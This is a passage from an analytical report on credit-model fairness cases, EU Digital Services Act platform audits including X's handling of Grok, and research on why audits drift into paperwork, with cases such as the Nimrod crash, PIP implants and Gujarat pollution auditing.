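One alleged fault was in the model for refinancing student loans, which until September 2017 used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a school's former students default. An applicant with a perfect record could lose points because other people from the same school had not repaid. The attorney general alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, affecting both approvals and loan terms. A simple comparison of the points each group lost could have revealed the gap.

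According to the attorney general, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes. The attorney general alleges that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. If a validator tests such a model against the decisions it learned from, a close match shows that the model has copied them, not that they were right.

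Until June 2023, an automatic rule rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, before anyone considered whether they could repay. Rejected applicants also sometimes received the wrong explanation. Employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted factors the models used, such as the applicant's school, so when the real reason was missing, they chose another. An applicant could then spend months fixing a problem that had not caused the rejection.

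The settlement does not specify how many people were harmed. It bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or school rank in its models and requires fair-lending tests every year and after events such as a model update. The Massachusetts Attorney General also said that the agreement is not an approval of Earnest's practices.

The CFPB's 2026 rule weakens part of the legal basis for a case like this. Massachusetts argued that using the cohort default rate violated ECOA and, through it, the state's consumer protection law. Its separate claim that the practice was unfair under state law does not depend on the federal regulation.

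### Upstart and the less discriminatory model

Upstart faced far more outside scrutiny than Earnest. Its platform uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans, based partly on their education. In 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, stating in it that the agency's staff did not intend to take action over the product described. In return, Upstart had to report regularly on its lending and compliance.

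In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some colleges serving minority students more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed the finding. Later that year the company, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges where one racial group predominates.

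Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable in Upstart's model was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It cautioned that its method could not rule out proxies, because a machine-learning model can combine harmless-looking variables into a proxy. It also found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. As the firm had explained in an earlier report, it measured that gap without adjusting for creditworthiness, so the gap does not prove a violation. The gap also does not show how many Black applicants would have repaid the loans they did not get.

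The gap led the monitor to search for a less discriminatory model, and it found one it thought would probably have worked. Upstart had replaced the model being examined before the analysis was complete, so the monitor instead recommended a method for future versions. Upstart adopted most of the monitor's advice, including a stricter impact-ratio threshold of 0.9, which the model in the worked example would fail. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

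An invented example shows the disagreement. Suppose Upstart's existing model scores 80 for accuracy, but chance variation means its real performance could be anywhere from 78 to 82. A fairer model scores 79. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because 79 is within that range. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models' scores. Both models are tested on the same applicants, so an unusually difficult sample would lower both scores and barely change the difference. Upstart might therefore find that the fairer model is worse by 1 point, give or take 0.3, and reject it.

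Upstart's method is better for testing whether the fairer model is less accurate, but it does not show whether the loss is large enough to matter to a business, which is what the monitor wanted to know. Relman Colfax observed that some lenders tolerate some decline in a model's performance before they rebuild it. Such a lender would struggle to argue that an equal decline is unacceptable when it comes from a fairer model. Upstart replied that it is different because it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

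The dispute matters because developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower. A lender that rejects every alternative with a measurably lower score can search for fairer models before each update, document the search carefully and never adopt one. The monitor warned that such testing "could largely favor process over substantive change".

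The monitor did not check whether the alternative model it argued for would have predicted risk less accurately for some groups, and it accepted that a court might side with Upstart. No court has decided the point in this dispute, and the CFPB's new rule has since removed disparate impact from the regulation that much of the argument relied on.

Public summaries can make such findings look better than they are. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says the monitor found no pricing disparities. The final report records some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to cross the monitor's threshold for further review.

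### Apple Card and the limits of a complaint

The best-known accusation against a credit model did not hold up legally. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder described a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, which made the card's credit decisions, already had a fair-lending programme meant to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model and prevent disparate impact.

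The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. The department analysed decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, reviewed thousands of pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, could identify the factors behind every decision that applicants had complained about to the department.

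The regulator did criticise the card's launch. Customer service staff could not explain surprising decisions, and customers had to wait six months before appealing their credit limits. US law required lenders to explain a decision only when they refused credit, so customers with puzzlingly low limits had no right to an explanation. These failings confused and frustrated customers, but they do not show that the fair-lending check had missed discrimination.

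The regulator's finding is strong evidence that Goldman Sachs did not treat women worse than equally qualified men. It is weaker evidence that the model was fair in a broader sense, because the regulator compared people with equivalent credit records. If women have thinner records because lenders put only their husbands' names on mortgages, this comparison treats the thinner record as a legitimate reason for different treatment. The Upstart monitor did not adjust for credit records when it measured approval gaps. The same model could therefore show a gap by the monitor's method and none by the regulator's, even if both calculations were correct.

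The New York State Department of Financial Services itself acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination and that the data behind a score may be lopsided. Payday lenders, for example, typically do not report loans that borrowers pay off, but unpaid ones often reach credit reports, so defaulting can lower a borrower's score while repaying does not raise it. Comparing men and women with the same score cannot show whether that score understates the creditworthiness of both.

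### What EU law requires of a credit score

In the European Union, borrowers have challenged credit scores mainly through data protection law. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have given them more power to question a score, but neither requires anyone to test whether the scoring model predicts repayment well.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her data, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.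 Anyone affected must have safeguards, which for contract and consent include the right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. The court added that a national law authorising such scores must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, but it set no performance threshold and did not require outside review.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade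 secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

An explanation of this kind can expose a mistake in one person's file, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. It would also remedy false reasons like those Earnest allegedly gave. Measuring a model's accuracy, however, requires comparing its predictions for many people with what those people later do. Each of the 200 creditworthy people refused in group B could truthfully be told that their credit history is short and that the model would have approved them with two more years of it. All 200 explanations could satisfy the court, but none would reveal that the model wrongly refuses 40 per cent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 10 per cent in the other. The EU AI Act adds accuracy requirements for credit scoring, but lets providers assess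 whether their own systems meet them.

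## What have audits of online platforms missed?

Outside auditors find breaches of EU law at almost every large online platform they examine, but their reports reveal little about harm. In the first two yearly rounds, auditors mostly examined documents and procedures. They seldom tested the algorithms that recommend and remove posts, and they often gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Some of the Commission's largest cases since then concern those duties.

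### A year under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services include social networks, marketplaces and pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Each year, a platform must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, public health, elections and fundamental rights. Freedom of expression is one of those rights, so the platform has to consider posts it wrongly removes as well as harmful posts it leaves up. It must then take measures to reduce the risks. It must also do a separate assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical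 impact" on these risks.

The platform then pays for its yearly outside audit, which also covers how well it assessed its risks. If a conclusion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, which the platform may refuse if it gives reasons. The platform publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its response, usually in late November. The Commission can use the reports in an investigation and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

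### What the first two rounds found

The auditor gives a conclusion on each obligation and an overall opinion on the platform, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. In 2024, all 19 audited platforms except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion. In 2025, 21 platforms published their audits on time. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive one. Positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, reports these counts in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

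The results show that auditors do not pass everything, but the overall opinion is too blunt to be of much use. Suppose an auditor checks 50 obligations and a platform has a 6 per cent chance of failing each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it fails none is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent, so more than 95 per cent of such platforms would get a negative overall opinion. At the 2024 failure rate of 11 per cent, 99.7 per cent would. A platform could fix almost half its breaches and still get a negative opinion. It would also get the same opinion whether it filed a report late or failed to protect children.

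The rise in positive conclusions is also hard to interpret. Four platforms were new to the 2025 round, and two others, Temu and XNXX, had not published. KPMG's three categories add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If a new auditor gives no conclusion on an obligation that the previous auditor judged negatively, the negative share falls even if the platform has not improved.

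Stripchat's clean result also warrants caution. Many auditors withhold conclusions on duties under investigation, and it is unclear whether a Commission investigation overlapped with the period Stripchat's auditor examined. There may be no later audit to compare it with, because the Commission no longer designates Stripchat as a very large platform.

Few of the negative conclusions in the 2024 audits concerned assessing and reducing risks, the duties closest to harm. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 audits from that year and found that most conclusions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. Only the platform X received negative ones. Auditors had largely checked whether a platform documented its process and linked each identified risk to a measure. Their recommendations were also procedural. At least three auditors told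 platforms to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not judge whether any feature already launched had needed one.

### How auditors checked the algorithms

The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors using this standard inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods suit an approval process that works the same way every month. But a recommendation algorithm changes as it learns from users and as engineers adjust it, so a control that works on the day of the inspection may not work a few weeks later.

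In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that depend on algorithms. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers used about 180 pages of published reports to record what the auditors examined, the evidence they cited, the limits they admitted and their conclusions.

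| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Relied on the age users had stated; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, and left age detection unexamined |
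| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political views | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

Auditors often measured different things under the same legal duty. EY's check of Instagram shows that users can find the setting, but the setting may barely change the feed. Blocking a keyword does not stop advertisers from reaching people with an illness through the videos they watch. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram also used nearly identical methods and reached nearly identical conclusions, although people use the two services differently.

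KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that its evidence was insufficient, while YouTube received positive conclusions without published accuracy figures. Solarova and colleagues suspect that auditors who are open about their limits produce worse results for their clients. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only four platforms and two audit firms, so the pattern could equally reflect something about TikTok or KPMG.

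Solarova and colleagues did not test any platform's behaviour, so they had no results to compare with the auditors'. They also did not have the confidential annexes, which may contain more detail. Their comparison shows that the published evidence is too thin to support some of the auditors' conclusions, but it cannot show that any of those conclusions were wrong.

In an earlier experiment, researchers checked the reasons TikTok displays for recommending videos, using accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34 per cent of the videos, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who accepted such explanations without testing them would be relying on false evidence about how the algorithm works.

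Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors use simulated users in the same way. In their example, one group of automated accounts is aged 14 to 17 and another 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, such as gaming or beauty. After building up a viewing history, each account uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditors count the ads that match its interests. If the minors' accounts do not get significantly fewer matching ads than the adults', the auditors would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

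That rule could fail compliant platforms and pass noncompliant ones. With too few accounts, even a large difference may not be statistically significant, so a compliant platform would fail. A platform that showed minors half as many profiled ads as adults could pass, although the DSA bans all such ads once the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. A better test would compare minors with different viewing histories while they all watch the same videos. If the gaming fans then see more gaming ads than the beauty fans, the platform is probably using their histories. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones and that other researchers often fail to replicate such tests.

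The auditors' own statements support the criticism that they avoided the algorithms. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, quotes EY's statement about YouTube that it offers no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. EY also agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, Facebook defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours.

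This approach can miss a failure that an ordinary user would notice. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that this option did not stay on in Facebook and Instagram. Holznagel found no mention of the problem in EY's audits. EY had not asked how long a user's choice must last, so it had no standard by which to fail the platforms.

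### Where researchers disagreed with the auditors

The rules on influencer advertising allow a more direct comparison between auditors and outside researchers. Platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial and must make the declaration visible to others. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared the first audits of eight social media platforms and found that the auditors considered all eight compliant, four with comments.

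The only procedure common to all eight audits was an interview with managers or other staff responsible for the tool. Auditors opened the labelling tool on all seven platforms that had one, but checked whether the label was visible on only five. Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was one video. At Pinterest, EY described labels for advertisers but did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest offers influencers. X had no labelling tool and expected users to add hashtags such as #ad. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, accepted this but recommended a proper label. X declined because the audit's conclusion had been positive.

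Earlier research by Annabell and her colleagues found that the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were too hard to find and their labels too hard to see. The auditors may still have applied the law correctly, because the DSA sets no threshold for how accessible a tool must be. But their disagreement with the researchers shows that a platform can pass an audit while many influencers fail to label their ads. The audits did bring some improvement. YouTube agreed to add the missing declaration tool to its mobile app after EY reported that it worked differently there.

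### Duties under investigation and X's change of auditor

In 2024, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that apply to Facebook, including those on assessing risks, reducing them and protecting minors. EY argued that the Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with these provisions and might have contrary evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry group of audit firms, recommends withholding conclusions in many such cases. AliExpress, Instagram and TikTok also received no conclusion on some of their risk duties. Albert suggests that the audit firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

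Holznagel finds no basis for these gaps in the DSA. EY confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully, so a lack of access was not the reason. Under the firms' practice, the most disputed duties can go unaudited for several years while the regulator investigates a suspected breach, although a reader might expect auditors to examine those duties most closely.

The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI Consulting still examined X's risk assessment and gave negative conclusions. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not provide it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their reach, which it treated only as a safety measure. FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy added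 to the risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret them differently. For the next round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of audits by then, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

Albert infers that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The timing supports this, but the DSA allows a change of auditor, and some EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence. Not every platform drops a critical auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger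 adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Paying the auditor may encourage leniency, but even a critical auditor cannot make the platform change.

### What X assessed before the Grok episode

In late 2025 and early 2026, many users of X used its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that then spread on X. The figure comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and no regulator has confirmed it.

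Vergnolle examined three annual risk reports by X and found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of them. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. X's measures to protect minors focused mostly on checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform, which do little for a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

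The DSA covers a service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle argues that Grok is one or the other, depending on the version. If she is right, X left a requirement untested. X might also have needed a separate assessment before launching the image-editing feature, but its annual reports show no sign of one. If Grok were legally a separate service, the gap would be in the rule instead. FTI's audit had already warned that X's method of assessing risks was weak. X might have caught the problem if it had accepted FTI's recommendations, but FTI's criticisms were not specifically about image generation.

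X has since accepted in its 2026 risk report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it mostly treats such images as something people make elsewhere and bring to X, according to Scott and Jahangir. The Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026, with no official finding yet on whether X broke the DSA. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones.

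### What the Commission found

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for transparency breaches, its first fine under the DSA. Among other things, X's paid blue checkmark misled users and its archive of advertisements was unreliable (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X is contesting the fine in court, and the United States is joining the case on its side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

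The fines in 2026 were larger and concerned harm more directly. The Commission fined Temu €200 million and then, in July, AliExpress €550 million, the highest DSA penalty at the time (Corder, 2026). AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). It had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products (Cyprus Mail, *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches*, 2026). Sellers could also get round its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category (datalawgy, *DSA tracker #10*). AliExpress plans to appeal (DW).

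An auditor could have found the category loophole by trying to list a few banned products. AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had withheld conclusions on risk duties and given a negative overall opinion, so the fine exposes a gap in what KPMG examined rather than showing that it wrongly passed AliExpress.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, which had been displayed billions of times in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk in its own annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides.

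The Commission has also acted on other platforms' risks. In November 2026, it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It also preliminarily found that Temu had not done enough to keep illegal products off its marketplace (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

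### Posts that platforms wrongly remove

All these cases concern harmful material that platforms allowed. There is much less evidence on lawful posts that platforms remove by mistake, even though software makes most removal decisions on some platforms. Automated systems carried out 98 per cent of the removals in Instagram's first DSA transparency report and 86 per cent in its fourth, according to figures collected in *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025).

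In its 2024 audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on some provisions, including those that require a platform to give users reasons for removing their content and to handle their complaints about removals. Users whose posts Facebook wrongly deleted therefore could not learn from the audit how well these safeguards worked.

Platforms also report each moderation decision to a public EU database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed about 630 million records that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The law requires platforms to submit records "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted theirs on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. Some other figures were implausible, such as the 47 million monthly users YouTube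 reported in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Instagram's first report counted 76.3 million removals, but the categories it listed added up to only 4.9 million. Sekwenz and colleagues treat the mismatch as a possible sign of misreporting. Much of the gap may have been spam, which Instagram did not list separately until its second report, where spam accounted for 29.6 million removals. By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder had fallen to about 2 per cent of the total. The figures had become more consistent, but the decisions they counted could still be wrong.

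Even if the database's records were perfect, outsiders could not tell from them how many removals were mistakes, because the records describe each decision without linking to the post. An outsider can see that a platform removed a post as hate speech but cannot read the post to check whether the decision was right. Giving vetted researchers access to internal data could help.

The DSA requires platforms to report the possible error rate of their automated moderation, but a rate based on successful appeals can be far too low. Suppose a platform removes one million posts and 50,000 of the removals are wrong. If a tenth of the affected users appeal and half of them win, the platform reverses 2,500 decisions and appears to have an error rate of 0.25 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. An auditor could estimate the true rate by asking trained reviewers to judge a random sample of all removed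 posts, whether or not users appealed. The auditor would also need to sample posts that stayed up, because a platform can reduce wrongful removals by removing less.

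## Why does checking turn into paperwork, and when does it still reduce harm?

Auditors who read a platform's policies instead of testing its algorithms follow a pattern that sociologists began to explain in the 1970s. Different researchers blame organisations' need to look legitimate, the habit of inspecting procedures, auditors' dependence on their clients, or vague rules. The evidence for these explanations ranges from theoretical essays to a field experiment with hundreds of factories. There is also good evidence that some inspections prevent injuries.

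### Procedures that exist for outsiders

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, whether or not they help the work. A hospital without the expected safety committee may lose its accreditation, so it sets one up. Following every such procedure exactly would harm the work, so managers quietly let practice differ from procedure, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". It can last for years without anyone lying, because managers and outsiders avoid looking too closely and trust that professionals do what the procedures describe. The student lender Earnest, whose policy required fair-lending certifications that its compliance officer allegedly never received, fits this description. But Meyer and Rowan offered a theory and did not measure how often procedures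 and practice diverge.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, applied similar ideas to Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997), as auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. An auditor cannot watch everything a hospital does, so examining the hospital's own system for controlling its work is cheaper. That system produces records, and the hospital then produces more because the auditor needs them. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The hospital may set up a compliance office that satisfies the auditor while the wards carry on as before, or the wards may change their work to suit whatever the auditor counts. For instance, nurses may rank patients carelessly if an auditor judges them by how fast they do it. Power relied mainly on case histories and did not compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones, so his book cannot establish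 that audits do more harm than good.

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, she argued that employers created equal-opportunity offices and written rules largely to show that they were paying attention to the law. She and her colleagues later read 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) that judges increasingly treated the existence of such offices and rules as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to define what counted as compliance. The court opinions do not show whether companies with these offices discriminated less than companies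 without them.

A military accident provides more direct evidence that a paper exercise can lead to deaths. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached.

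BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, it did not disclose this when it presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The exercise was already meant to look for such hazards, so the fault was that nobody tested whether this requirement had been met. An inquiry into one crash cannot show how many other safety cases assume their conclusions, but it does show that independent review adds nothing if the reviewer approves the work without reading it.

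### Certifying the factory's procedures

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality management system and reviewed a design file that described an approved medical gel. For years PIP instead filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term health threat. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

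TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone and the records of its purchase. In those years it did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

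The EU Court of Justice ruled on her case in February 2017. It confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when they must pay damages. It also held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. If a notified body looks only at what the manufacturer shows it, it may never get such evidence, and this duty would then never begin.

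PIP is a case of false evidence. A laboratory test of an implant bought from a hospital might have stopped the company, but a better-written procedure would not have, because the company was determined to lie about following it. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act also relies heavily on providers' quality management systems, so the same question arises of how often an assessor has to examine the product itself.

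### When the client pays the auditor

In many certification schemes, the company under review chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, as FTI Consulting lost X. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator removes the auditor's dependence on the company.

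Under a 1996 court order, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any auditor it caught cheating, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one could cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

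The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

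The engineers also rechecked some of the plants that remained under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

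Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants' average. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers cap the highest readings, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

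The amount of pollution, which determines the harm, fell substantially, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A regulator that counted only compliant readings would have concluded that the new system had achieved almost nothing. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most reason to clean up, even if they stayed above it.

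Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but nobody randomised its timing. The changes probably depend on each other. An auditor assigned by the regulator can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor whose fee does not cover laboratory costs has little choice but to invent some results.

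### Rules that a weak audit can satisfy

An honest and independent auditor can still produce a worthless audit if the rules require too little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how American crime laboratories test software that interprets mixed DNA samples. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if someone else did. A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and since 2020 a national standard, ASB 018, has set out what the tests should cover.

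The researchers compared the standard with five published test reports on a program called STRmix, from four laboratories. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, although each fell well short of the standard's aims. The standard is supposed to establish which kinds of DNA sample the software can handle, but it only tells laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging how many people's DNA is in the sample, without saying what either involves. None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

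Analysts must estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter that number into the software, and they often get it wrong. In one New York test, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Two of the five reports describe tests that avoided this problem by using the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. The standard permits this because it defines the system as software and hardware and leaves out the analyst. Maryland's laboratory recorded false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and concluded that the software performed "as expected", but it had never stated what error rate it would accept.

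These gaps can matter to defendants because federal judges have excluded results for samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, and excluding results is harder when the laboratory sets no range. At least one federal court has counted compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the evidence, much as the judges in Edelman's research gave employers credit for having an equal-opportunity office.

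Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only Maryland's stated that it complied. The study therefore shows how little the wording requires, but not whether official assessors accept that little or whether any court convicted the wrong person. Still, it matters that laboratories could have met a new standard with tests they had finished before it existed.

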